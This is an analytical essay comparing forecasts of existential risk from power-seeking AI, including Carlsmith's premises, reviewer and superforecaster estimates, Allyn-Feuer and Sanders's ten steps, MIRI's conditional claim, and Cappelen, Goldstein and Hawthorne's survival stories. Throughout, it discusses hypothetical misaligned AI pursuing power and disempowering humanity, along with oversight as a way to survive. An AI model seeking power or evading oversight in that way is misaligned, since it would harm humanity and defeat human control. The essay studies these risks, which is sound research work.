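The anonymous software engineer, who gave 50%, thought that demand for machine learning might slow down. This doubt concerns the half of the premise that Carlsmith was assuming, according to the reviewers' form, so the engineer was probably scoring a broader claim than Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel were. The anonymous computer scientist, who also gave 50%, was hesitant about the definition of APS systems.

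The other low scores are harder to explain. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, gave 50%, but his main objections were about other parts of the report. He wanted more discussion of timelines and thought Carlsmith's account of deployment treated developers as too rational and paid too little attention to their biases. Levinstein gave 65%, and his main objections were about what happens once AI is powerful, including the possibility that people will hand over power voluntarily.

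These scores make a limited difference to the totals. If a reviewer who gives the incentives premise 50% became certain of it and kept their other answers the same, their total would only double. Nanda's would rise from 9% to about 18%. Even Thorstad's would rise only fivefold, to about one in a million.

### Soares leaves the premise out

Soares gave no separate number for incentives. He used three steps:

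- APS systems will be feasible by 2070 (85%).
- If they are feasible, alignment will be much harder than building a misaligned system that looks attractive (95%).
- If both of these are true, deployed misaligned systems will cause an existential catastrophe (95%).

These probabilities multiply to about 77%. The second step has no condition about incentives, so any doubt about whether people will want APS systems has to be counted in the last two steps.

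Soares's reason seems to be that he objected to how Carlsmith divided up the argument. He was worried about the multiple-stage problem and thought that survival requires many things to go right. If it needed six things, each with an 80% chance, humanity would survive only about 26% of the time. Carlsmith instead treats each premise as a way for humanity to escape. Lifland similarly complained that Carlsmith's approach focuses on avoiding a catastrophe when people should be asking how to reach a state where one is very unlikely.

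Soares left out the premise but still accounted for the building step. His last 95% covers everything from wanting an APS system to building it, deploying it and losing control, so he must have thought it at least 95% likely that people would build one if they could, even if alignment were very hard. The figure doesn't show how he would have divided the remaining 5% between people refusing to build, people building safely and people containing the damage.

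### The superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, recruited 21 superforecasters to review the report, with funding from Open Philanthropy. Their survey was very similar to the reviewers' form, with an extra question about the multiple-stage objection. Carlsmith reported these medians from May 2023:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible | 65% | 80% |
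| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% |
| Deployed systems cause serious damage | 65% | 25% |
| They disempower humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith in every premise up to the deployment of a dangerous system, and much less worried about the later ones. Their medians for the first two premises multiply to 72%, compared with his 52%. Timing may explain part of the difference, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months before the superforecasters made their forecasts, and most of the reviewers had written before its release.

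Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives 0.2%, not 1%. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the product of medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three people score two premises at 20% and 90%, 90% and 20%, and 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. But the three people's own products are 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median product is 18%. For the same reason, the 72% is only a rough guide to what a typical superforecaster thought about the first two premises together.

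The superforecasters also gave 6% on a separate question about existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. The two questions had different terms, so the answers don't directly contradict each other, but the 1% shouldn't be taken as their complete view of the danger from AI.

### Where they put a ban

Reviewers who expected people to refuse to build APS systems had no obvious place to say so on the form, unless they expected a ban early enough to lower the feasibility score.

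Aschenbrenner did expect people to be cautious, but almost entirely after deployment. He imagined a "particularly scary warning shot", an early accident that people manage to contain, followed by a moratorium while they use simpler AI to work on alignment. He thought societies were far too wary of new technology. He noted that the Johnson & Johnson covid vaccine was suspended over very rare side effects, and that no country deliberately infected volunteers in 2020 to test vaccines faster, though the first to do so could have gained a large advantage.

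Carlsmith replied that a global moratorium would be a lot to ask of governments. He added that few systems might be dangerous enough to cause an accident that frightened the world into stopping a profitable industry, but too weak to succeed in taking power. He accepted that people are often cautious about new technology, but cited gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, as a counterexample.

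If societies are as cautious as Aschenbrenner thought, some might also refuse to build APS systems before any accident happens. That possibility should have lowered his estimate for serious damage from deployed systems, but he kept Carlsmith's 65%. He also kept Carlsmith's 80% for incentives, which is reasonable given the premise's wording. He gave lower figures than Carlsmith for feasibility, which he doubted on technical grounds, and for the last two premises. He put disempowerment at 20% instead of 40%, and the premise that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe at 50% instead of 95%.

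Garfinkel's own summary of the argument describes the building step more clearly than the form does. He wrote that people who are unsure whether an APS system will be safe "may go ahead with development or deployment" because of competition, mistakes about the risk, and the growing number of groups that would each have to decide. Other readers combine the steps. The summary in the Alignment Newsletter (2021) opens its quick version of the argument with "We will likely build highly capable and agentic AI systems", which covers feasibility, incentives and building in one sentence.

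The scores for the fourth premise give some idea of whether the reviewers thought people would build APS systems. Wallace gave that premise 95%, so he must have thought there was at least a 95% chance that people would build and deploy these systems if the first three premises were true. He doubted more than any other reviewer that people would be able to build them, but he was among the most confident that they would if they could. Kokotajlo and Lifland each gave 90%, which also leaves only a small chance that people would choose not to.

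The superforecasters' 25% is much less informative, because it fits both a world in which people almost certainly build APS systems and nearly always keep them under control, and one in which they probably never build them. The software engineer's 10% is ambiguous in the same way, though this reviewer expected early accidents to teach people how to prevent serious ones. The engineer also criticised Carlsmith's comparison with climate change, because far more people and companies can emit carbon than will be able to build an APS system. If so, a ban on APS systems would have to be enforced against far fewer organisations than a ban on emissions.

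## Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten steps to transformative AGI by 2043

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry to Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) split the arrival of very advanced AI into ten steps and multiplied the ten probabilities to get 0.4%. One step is that regulation doesn't get in the way. This step accounts for the possibility that people refuse to build APS systems, which had no obvious place in the form that Open Philanthropy gave Carlsmith's reviewers.

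Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in the physics of computer chips. They estimated a 0.4% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2043. None of their steps concerns what the AI would do afterwards, so their estimate doesn't measure the same thing as Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe.

### A very high bar

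The contest asked about AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this transformative AGI. They take the question to require that such AI already be in large-scale use by 2043. They set the cost limit at $25 an hour, including computing, a share of the cost of training and a robot body where the job needs one. They meant this limit to be generous, since about 90% of the world's workers earned less.

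This standard is much harder to meet than Carlsmith's feasibility premise. A machine as intelligent as a person that advises governments and writes well-cited scientific papers would not count if it cost too much to run. An APS system only has to outperform the best people at some powerful tasks, so many APS systems could exist in 2043 even if Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explain the high bar by dividing existential dangers into two kinds. A superintelligent system might do something exceptional once, such as designing a virus that kills everyone, in which case its running costs hardly matter. Or AI might endanger people by taking over large amounts of ordinary work, which it can do only if it is cheap and plentiful. They assume that the contest's judges were worried about the second kind. They conclude that humanity has about twenty years before existential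 risk from AI becomes pressing, but this doesn't follow, because one very expensive system might be enough to design the virus.

### The ten steps

Each probability is conditional on the steps above it. The last column is the running product.

| Step | Kind | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People invent the algorithms | Technical | 60% | 60% |
| 2. People find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do | Technical | 40% | 24% |
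| 3. Running it costs less than $25 an hour | Cost, partly technical | 16% | 3.8% |
| 4. People invent cheap, capable robots and make them in large numbers | Technical and production | 60% | 2.3% |
| 5. Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | Production | 46% | 1.06% |
| 6. Human regulation doesn't derail progress | Human decision | 70% | 0.74% |
| 7. AI itself doesn't cause a delay | Decision by AI, or by people on its advice | 90% | 0.67% |
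| 8. War doesn't derail progress | Human decision, mostly not about AI | 70% | 0.47% |
| 9. Pandemics don't derail progress | Outside event | 90% | 0.42% |
| 10. A severe depression doesn't derail progress | Outside event | 95% | 0.40% |

Ruling out interruption by regulation would raise the total from 0.40% to 0.57%. Ruling out all five kinds of interruption would raise it to only 1.06%. The total is low mostly because of the estimates for technology, cost and production.

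But regulation lowers the total so little only because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are so pessimistic about the other steps. A 70% probability for the regulation step reduces the product of the others by three-tenths, so it matters more to people who are more confident that this AI can be built. For someone certain of the five steps about technology and production, the total would be about 38%, and ruling out regulation as an obstacle would raise it to 54%.

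### Where the 70% comes from

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders begin with technologies that people could have had but didn't, such as the wheel in Mesoamerica, and others that people have but hold back from using fully, such as biological weapons, nuclear power and human cloning. They then explain why people might hold back AGI too. Society might come to fear an existential catastrophe, or decide that it is wrong to create and delete AGIs at will. Countries that are behind might stop a rival from getting further ahead. They also expect job losses and national security worries to push governments to act.

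They nonetheless say that people will most likely not stall the technology, because of what it could do for the economy and for people's lives, and they "guess" a probability of 70%. Nearly everything they discuss is a reason to expect regulation, and their case against expecting it is one sentence about benefits. In that sentence they argue from strong incentives to build, about as briefly as Carlsmith does in his talk.

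Their figure for avoiding derailment by war is also 70%, but they support it in much more detail. They collect about 30 forecasts of nuclear war, world war and conflict over Taiwan, where the company TSMC made the most advanced AI chips. From these they estimate a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past the deadline, which gives a 30% chance of derailment. For regulation, they offer no similar forecasts and don't separately estimate how likely a law is and how much it would slow development.

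The 30% chance of derailment by regulation covers delay as well as prohibition. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that "even a relatively small delay" could be decisive, since they think transformative AGI would probably arrive in the last five years before the deadline if it met the deadline at all. One of their examples is the restriction on genetic tests sold directly to American consumers, which lasted from 2013 to 2017. A pause of that length could easily count as a derailment, even if work then resumed at full speed.

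They also apply the steps to 2100, and there they raise the regulation figure from 70% to 90%. Over that much time, only a very long halt should matter, so very roughly two-thirds of the original 30% is for delays and one-third is for something more lasting. The 70% is therefore the wrong probability for the building step in Carlsmith's argument. If a pause moved transformative AGI from 2042 to 2047, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would count that as a derailment, but the AGI would still be built more than two decades before Carlsmith's deadline.

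The order of the steps is also a little odd. Regulation comes after the growth in chips and electricity, so read literally, the 70% for regulation applies to a world where the factories and power stations have already been built. Governments that wanted to stop AGI would probably have acted sooner. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit in a footnote that another order might make more sense. The multiplication still works if their 46% for chips and electricity assumes that nobody has banned or destroyed anything, which seems to be how they estimated it.

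None of the ten steps is about incentives. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that investors would pay for everything AGI might need when the return is uncertain, but they count this doubt in the step on chips and electricity. A government ban on AGI and an investor's refusal to fund it as unprofitable therefore lower the probabilities of different steps, though both are decisions not to build.

### The multiple-stage objection

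Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say themselves that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the misuse of such methods the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples is the American forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%, and Trump won. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's three complaints:

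1. People don't update enough on the earlier stages. A Trump who had already won five stages would be a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind, so the sixth stage should have been better than a coin flip. Even people who know this find it hard to imagine being as surprised as they would really be.
2. People ignore other routes, so they treat a stage as necessary when the result could come about without it.
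3. People prefer middling probabilities to very high ones, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how slightly low estimates for many stages also produce a very low total. For example, if ten steps each have an 80% chance and a cautious reader gives each of them 70%, the total is 2.8% instead of 10.7%. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) goes further, claiming that the method systematically underestimates the probability of outcomes such as AI takeover.

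Jeff Kaufman replied to Yudkowsky, who had used his estimate of the chance that cryonics would work as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example. Cryonics is freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman answered that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones, and that he had looked for other routes to success and found none likely enough to matter. He wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the total probability had been high enough, so he wasn't a sceptic looking for extra stages. But he admitted that his first version gave too much probability to failure for "other" reasons, and that it is very hard to imagine the earlier stages as having happened.

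Kaufman still thinks the method is usually a good one. Businesses use it to predict how many people will get through each stage of a process, such as visiting a website and then buying something, and he says it works much better than guessing the final number directly. This is a fair defence of multiplying, but a business can estimate each stage from counts of past visitors, and no such data exist for a step like scaling up chip production for AGI.

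Carlsmith, who cites both Yudkowsky and Kaufman, answers that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen. His own overall estimate barely changed when he cut his premises from six to three. Before the contest, its judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. In their ten steps, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that AGI might need 100 large power stations, which could cost $1 trillion, a requirement that is easy to overlook when giving a single figure like the judges'.

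Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also try to show that their method isn't rigged to give low probabilities. They use it to estimate a 41% chance of transformative AGI by 2100, partly because they no longer require AGI to learn faster than people do. This shows that a long list of steps can give a high probability, but not that their figures for 2043 are right, since someone could misjudge the conditional probabilities for 2043 and still be confident about 2100.

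### Two of the steps recalculated

The cost step is a good place to check for a failure to update. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a computer matching the human brain would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour to run in 2023. They expect chips to become perhaps 10 to 100 times as cost-effective, which isn't nearly enough, so AGI would also have to need far less computing than a brain does. Because they don't know how much it will need, they give a 10% chance to each of ten ranges, from less than a hundred-thousandth of a brain to more than 100,000 brains. Combining this with their forecast for chips gives a 16% chance for the cost step.

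But the cost step assumes that people have already invented the algorithms and found a way to teach AGI quickly. That would be very hard if AGI needed more than ten brains' worth of computing, because by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures it would cost about $300,000 an hour or more, even on chips 100 times as cost-effective as those of 2023. Four of their ten ranges are that high. If we drop those four and spread the probability evenly over the other six, the probability of the cost step rises from 16% to about 26%. They could reply that researchers might work out the algorithms on smaller systems, in which case the right probability is between those two figures.

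The learning step is a better test of the complaint about other routes. People take decades to learn a skilled job, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that AGI would miss the deadline if it had to learn in the same way. They describe three possible shortcuts:

- practice in realistic simulations;
- training on huge collections of recordings of people at work;
- many machines practising at once and sharing what they learn.

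Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think one of these three shortcuts, a combination of them, or something else would have to succeed, and they put the chance of that at 40%. If the three shortcuts were independent and there were no other routes, each would need about a 16% chance of working to give that total. If each had a 30% chance instead, the chance that at least one works would be 66%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did consider other routes, but may have given them too little weight.

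The opposite mistake is to treat several routes as independent when they are likely to fail together. Some jobs may be hard to simulate, record and practise for the same reason, perhaps because success depends on how particular people react over many months. For those jobs, having three routes does not make success much more likely than having one.

Accepting the objection, with 26% for cost and 66% for learning, raises the total from 0.4% to about 1.1%, which is still far below the judges' range.

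The complaint about middling probabilities may be more serious. Six of the ten figures are between 40% and 70%, and those six alone multiply to 3.2%. The 46% for chips and electricity is the average chance of meeting seven possible requirements, treated as equally likely, that range from easily achievable to nearly impossible. This method tends to give a middling figure whenever people know very little.

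### The forecast in late 2026

Nobody can yet say that the forecast was wrong, because 2043 is still 17 years away, but some of its reasoning now looks weak. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that models like GPT-4 had little ability to plan, reflect or search, and they didn't expect such models to lead to AGI without new breakthroughs. Developers now sell agents that plan, and the best systems can do research tasks that take experts hours or days. This should raise the 60% for algorithms, though not to 100%, since METR found that AI still couldn't make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

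The learning step also looks easier than it did, at least for work on computers. AI writes most of Anthropic's code without needing twenty years of on-the-job training. But programs are easy to test, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were also thinking of jobs like summer camp counsellor, which have little training data.

The evidence on cost is indirect. Anthropic would be unlikely to hand over a quarter of its research and development to AI that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars an hour to do one person's work. So much skilled work probably needs far less computing than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate for a whole brain. They allowed for this possibility but didn't give it enough weight to raise their probability for the cost step above 16%. The work that AI can't yet do may need more computing.

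They also doubted that AI would speed up its own development before it was cheap and very capable, arguing that a lack of money, rather than of clever people, was holding back research. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI, is evidence against this. It is much weaker evidence against their view of factories and power stations, which take years to build however clever the designer is. But with investment in AI infrastructure at record levels, their 46% estimate for chips and electricity should probably rise too. We can infer little about robots from progress in software. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that for AI to do a tenth of the world's work, manufacturers might have to make 40 million robots a year.

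The researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave a far higher estimate, a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2042. That forecast concerns only what is feasible and assumes nothing disrupts progress, so the fairest comparison leaves out mass production and all five interruptions. The probabilities of the remaining four steps multiply to 2.3%, still only about a twentieth of the survey's figure. But the same researchers didn't expect the chance of automating every occupation to reach 50% until 2098, so their answers don't clearly refute a low estimate for 2043.

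Someone who now treats algorithms, learning and cost as certain and keeps the other seven figures gets about 10%. Robots, chips and electricity account for much of the remaining doubt, but decisions to hold back are no longer minor. Ruling out regulation would raise that 10% to about 15%.

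## Later versions that cite current building or leave it as an "if"

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated the decision to hold back AI as a separate step with its own probability. Carlsmith didn't do this when he cut his report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection. He announced the new version in March 2023 in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2023), and it came out as a chapter of the collection in 2025.

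### Carlsmith's chapter

The chapter keeps the six premises. The first is that it will become "possible and financially feasible to build relevantly powerful and agentic AI systems", and the second is that there will be strong incentives "to do so". Carlsmith had already worded the premises this way in the abstract of the full report.

The short wording leaves readers to work out what "relevantly powerful" means. Thorstad lists doubts about systems "powerful enough to disempower humanity by 2070" among the ways to resist the feasibility premise. That is a higher bar than Carlsmith's definition of an APS system, under which a system only has to outperform the best people at some powerful tasks. A reader who uses the higher bar should give the feasibility premise a lower probability and the disempowerment premise a higher one, because the systems in question could disempower humanity if they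 tried. Lowering the probability of feasibility while keeping Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment would count the same doubt twice.

In the chapter's conclusion, Carlsmith gives no percentages for the separate premises. He thinks it "more likely than not" that powerful AI agents will become feasible within his lifetime, expects strong incentives to create and deploy them, and puts the total risk above 10%. "More likely than not" is consistent with his keeping the first two premises at 65% and 80%, in which case the other four would have to multiply to more than 19%, about twice his 2021 figure. It is also consistent with his raising the first two to 95% each, in which case the other four would need to multiply to only about 11%.

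In that passage he states both premises as his own expectations. His support for them is presumably the same as in the full report, where he relies mostly on other people's work for feasibility and partly on his own arguments for incentives. But he adds that the incentives will exist "among many actors, of widely varying levels of social responsibility". This supports the claim that advanced AI will be built as well as the claim that it will be deployed, because with many such actors it hardly matters whether the typical one would refrain.

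### Thorstad's labels

Thorstad, one of the collection's editors, takes the list of premises in his paper from the chapter, including the first two, which he labels Possibility and Incentives.

By dropping the conditions, he loses more information than one might expect. Suppose a reader gives Possibility 65% and Incentives 80%, each considered alone. The chance that both are true could be anywhere from 45% to 65%. It is 65% if strong incentives exist in every world where people can build the systems, and 45% if people can build the systems in every world without strong incentives. Multiplying the two gives 52%, which is only one value in that range. If the reader treats all six of Carlsmith's probabilities this way, the chance that all six premises are true could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

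Incentives is also hard to interpret without its condition, because readers may disagree about whether people can have a strong incentive to build something that nobody can build. One reader might say they can, because a machine that could cure every disease would be worth a fortune whether or not anyone knows how to make it. Another might say that an incentive exists only once there is something to invest in. Suppose both accept Carlsmith's 65% for feasibility and his 80% for incentives in worlds where the systems are feasible. In the remaining worlds, the first reader gives strong incentives a 95% chance and the second gives them no chance. Their unconditional probabilities for Incentives are then about 85% and 52%, and multiplying these by 65% gives about 55% and 34%. Both readers should instead multiply 65% by the 80% they agree on, which gives a 52% chance that the systems are feasible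 and the incentives are strong.

In an earlier version of the paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) suggested that people who want to reject Incentives might raise "financial or sociopolitical challenges", arguing that no actor with the means to build such systems will have strong incentives to do so. The 2026 version omits this suggestion. The argument is hard to make because it has to hold for every actor with the means, and it is hard to reconcile with how much AI companies now spend. A "sociopolitical" challenge might include a ban, because heavy penalties make building less attractive. But in that case people would lack a strong incentive to build, which is different from refusing to build despite having one.

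Thorstad's main objection to the later premises applies well to this gap. He separates the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

He applies this to AI systems, but it is just as true of the people who build them. A laboratory could gain enormously from an APS system and still care more about avoiding a disaster. But some people do rob banks, so even if most developers have scruples, others may still build APS systems.

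### What present efforts show

Carlsmith comes closer to giving evidence in his conclusion, where he writes that some of us are "currently pouring resources into learning how to build" something like a second advanced species. In the full report, he only assumed that some would go ahead.

*The Problem* is an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares have long worked. It begins in a similar way, with the fact that the leading AI companies say they want to build AI general enough to do anything a person can do.

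This is strong evidence that companies have incentives to build advanced AI, since they rarely spend so much on something they have no reason to want. It also makes feasibility more likely, because the money pays for the research. It is weaker evidence that advanced AI will be built, because the technology may not work, or companies may learn about the dangers and stop.

Comparing two kinds of world shows the weakness. In one, developers will go all the way to APS systems as soon as they can. In the other, they will push ahead for now but stop when they get close and see the danger. Both would contain a lot of investment today. If the present level of investment would occur in 95% of worlds of the first kind and 80% of the second, a reader who began by thinking the two equally likely should move only from 50% to about 54% in favour of the first.

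One reply is that there is no clear point at which building advanced AI begins. Companies learn how to train a stronger system largely by training one, so learning how to build it is hard to separate from building it. A developer might pass its intended stopping point without noticing, especially if nobody has agreed on what that point is. The second kind of world may therefore be less common than it sounds, though this depends on how AI development works, not on how much money is invested in it.

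MIRI gives further reasons to doubt that people will stop. Cautious projects may halt voluntarily, but that doesn't stop incautious ones. The more the world economy depends on AI, the more it will cost to shut AI down. And clear evidence of danger might not create the political will for an international halt. These reasons support the building step much better than the fact that companies are trying. But they don't show that a halt will fail, because governments sometimes accept large costs when they are frightened enough.

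### Building as an "if"

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also its main claim. *The Problem*, a separate work whose main author is Rob Bensinger, contains almost the same sentence, "If anyone builds ASI, everyone dies." MIRI defines ASI (artificial superintelligence) as AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones.

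A claim of this form is about what would follow if somebody built ASI. It doesn't imply that anybody will. To get the probability of catastrophe from it, a reader has to add the probability of building, and strictly also the risk of catastrophe in a world where nobody builds ASI:

P(catastrophe) = P(someone builds ASI) × P(catastrophe | someone builds ASI) + P(nobody builds ASI) × P(catastrophe | nobody builds ASI)

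Suppose two people both think ASI, if built, would have a 95% chance of causing catastrophe, and both ignore other dangers. One thinks there is a 90% chance that somebody will build it, so her total risk of catastrophe is about 86%. The other expects a lasting ban and puts the chance that anybody will build it at 10%, for a total of 9.5%. Both could agree with nearly all of an argument that ASI would cause catastrophe if built.

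The conditional needs no premise about incentives because it doesn't depend on why ASI is built. In Carlsmith's argument, incentives help explain why APS systems would come to exist and why people would be tempted to deploy them. The conditional starts by supposing that ASI exists. MIRI holds that the result is the same whether a company or an army builds it, in a democracy or a dictatorship. By the same reasoning, it wouldn't matter whether the builder wanted money, military power or an interesting research project.

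*The Problem* does mention incentives, but to support a different claim, that ASI would have goals. MIRI notes that goal-oriented behaviour is economically useful and that leading companies are deliberately trying to produce it. Its deeper reason for expecting goals is that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal.

MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which keeps playing for a win however often its opponent blocks its plans. MIRI thinks that a system able to manage a large engineering project would need similar persistence, and that chatbots that don't seem goal-oriented are bad at long projects because they lack it. If MIRI is right, most of the doubt behind Carlsmith's 80% disappears, because a system better than people at everything would have to be good at long projects.

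Feasibility isn't needed for the conditional either, though MIRI argues for it anyway. Its claim is that AI won't get stuck at the level of the best human scientists:

- Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than brain cells can fire.
- AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, needed three days to go from knowing nothing about Go to playing far better than any person, without studying human games.
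- AI systems could improve their own design, as in Good's intelligence explosion.
- Evolution couldn't easily give people bigger brains, because the birth canal can widen only so far before it interferes with walking. A developer can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

Most of these points concern what is physically possible. The last one leaves out that ten times as many chips cost roughly ten times as much. MIRI would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any person within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. It mainly argues for feasibility directly, but it supports its timing partly by quoting Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on how soon AI might reach one of his company's danger thresholds.

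The famous sentence is also stronger than the argument behind it. It sets no limits on time or method, so read literally it covers a superintelligence that careful scientists build in 2300. Elsewhere MIRI limits the claim to researchers who build ASI "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". It expects that safer ways of building AI exist in principle, and that finding them could take several generations of researchers. Someone who thinks people will build ASI only after researchers find those ways could accept the limited claim and still expect a good outcome. A forecaster would therefore need to add the probability that somebody builds ASI before people know how to do it safely.

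### The forecast behind the "if"

MIRI's essay also makes a second conditional claim, which is easy to mistake for the first. It calls human extinction "the default outcome" if governments don't intervene, and MIRI's research leaders put the probability at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response in the near term. This claim assumes that governments fail to act, but not that anyone builds ASI, so the 90% must already include the chance that somebody does.

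That makes it possible to work backwards. Assume that the extinction MIRI has in mind comes only from ASI. Then

P(extinction | no response) = P(someone builds ASI | no response) × P(extinction | no response, and someone builds ASI)

Neither factor can be more than 100%, so if their product is above 90%, each must be above 90%. If they were equal, each would be about 95%. MIRI's research leaders are therefore committed to a very confident forecast that, without government action, people can and will build ASI. That forecast has to account for the feasibility premise, the building step, and any chance that developers would back out.

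The forecast has no stated deadline, which makes it easier to accept than a similar forecast for 2070, since developers who fail or hesitate for fifty years could still build ASI later. But the lack of a deadline also allows more time for people to learn how to build ASI safely, which makes extinction less certain once somebody builds it.

MIRI's 90% applies only if there is no aggressive response, and MIRI doesn't say how likely such a response is, so the figure isn't an overall probability of extinction. If there is a 50% chance of a response that removes the danger completely, the overall probability is 45%. If the chance is 80%, it is 18%. The 90% therefore can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's "greater than 10%", which isn't conditional on policy and should already allow for governments stopping the research. The disagreement is still large, since Soares put the unconditional risk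 by 2070 above 77% when he reviewed Carlsmith's report.

### Why people who want a ban say "if"

MIRI wants a worldwide ban on developing ASI, at least until scientists agree that they can build it without destroying humanity. The wording "if anyone builds it" suits this aim because it implies that people can prevent the disaster by making sure nobody builds ASI. A flat prediction of extinction would suggest that there is nothing left to do, and a successful ban would prove that prediction wrong, while the conditional warning would still be correct.

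But the conditional alone isn't enough to justify a ban. There is little point in banning something that nobody would have made. If catastrophe happens only when somebody builds ASI, and the ban affects only whether that happens, then:

reduction in risk = [P(someone builds ASI without a ban) − P(someone builds ASI despite a ban)] × P(catastrophe | someone builds ASI)

If the last term is 95%, a ban that lowers the chance of building ASI from 95% to 20% lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 71 percentage points. If people would almost certainly not have built ASI anyway, and the ban lowers the chance from 5% to 1%, the risk falls by less than 4 points. Even that might be worth a lot when the catastrophe is extinction, but it is a much harder case to make to a government that expects AI to make the country rich. So a campaigner for a ban does need to forecast how likely ASI is to be built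 without one, but not whether the ban will happen.

The word "anyone" also determines what kind of ban MIRI has to ask for. If one builder is enough to kill everybody, a law that binds only some countries leaves the danger in place, and MIRI says that oversight in the United States and a few close allies wouldn't suffice. Its first priority is an "off switch", the ability to shut down the most advanced AI projects or impose a general ban. Governments would have to find out who is doing the work, track the computer hardware, and confine advanced AI research to a limited number of monitored places. In a stepwise argument, these controls affect whether ASI can be built as well as whether anyone decides to build it, because they work partly by making it impossible to build outside the monitored sites.

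MIRI compares ASI to a "global suicide bomb", which kills whoever builds it along with everyone else. A government that believed this would have little reason to race its rivals, since building ASI first would gain it nothing. Strong incentives to build ASI exist largely because the people who might build it don't believe it would kill everyone, or think theirs would be the exception. If MIRI persuaded enough of them, its forecast of what happens by default would become less likely to come true, though a single well-funded group that remained unconvinced could still build ASI.

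## Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne: a technical limit and a ban as separate ways to survive

MIRI's warning about what happens "if anyone builds it" becomes a prediction only with a further claim, that somebody will. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), use both claims as premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If they do, they will destroy humanity.

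Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use "extremely powerful" to mean able to threaten humanity's survival, a higher bar than Carlsmith sets for an APS system. Destruction covers extinction, a population collapse lasting thousands of years, and a world that AI dominates so completely that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It doesn't cover a world in which AI governs but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. The argument covers the next few thousand years, while Carlsmith's stops at 2070.

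Humanity survives if either premise is false. Cappelen and colleagues describe four "survival stories":

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight.** Extremely powerful AI exists, and people can reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity.

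Either plateau would make the first premise false, and alignment or oversight would make the second false. Carlsmith made a similar list by negating his six premises, but he had no separate entry for a world that can build dangerous AI and decides not to.

Cappelen and colleagues want to shift the burden of proof. They argue that anyone who expects humanity to survive is relying on a story that may be just as speculative as the stories of AI catastrophe people often dismiss. In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, the mathematician Olle Häggström similarly argues that most people who oppose a moratorium on AI development are implicitly betting on a technical obstacle or on easy alignment, and should say how confident they are.

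### Splitting the premise about building

The first premise is about what will exist, so it covers feasibility, incentives and building all at once. The two plateaus divide it into the questions of whether people can build extremely powerful AI and whether humanity forbids it:

P(extremely powerful AI) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no cultural plateau | no technical plateau)

Chalmers listed a ban among his defeaters but didn't estimate how likely one was. Cappelen and colleagues give a ban its own probability, conditional on there being no technical limit, so that the same survival isn't counted twice. If humanity banned research that would have failed anyway, it would be unclear which plateau had saved it. They compare this to being stranded on an island when either of two companies might send a boat. If both boats come, it hardly matters which company gets the credit. To work out the chance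 of rescue, you need to know how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first doesn't.

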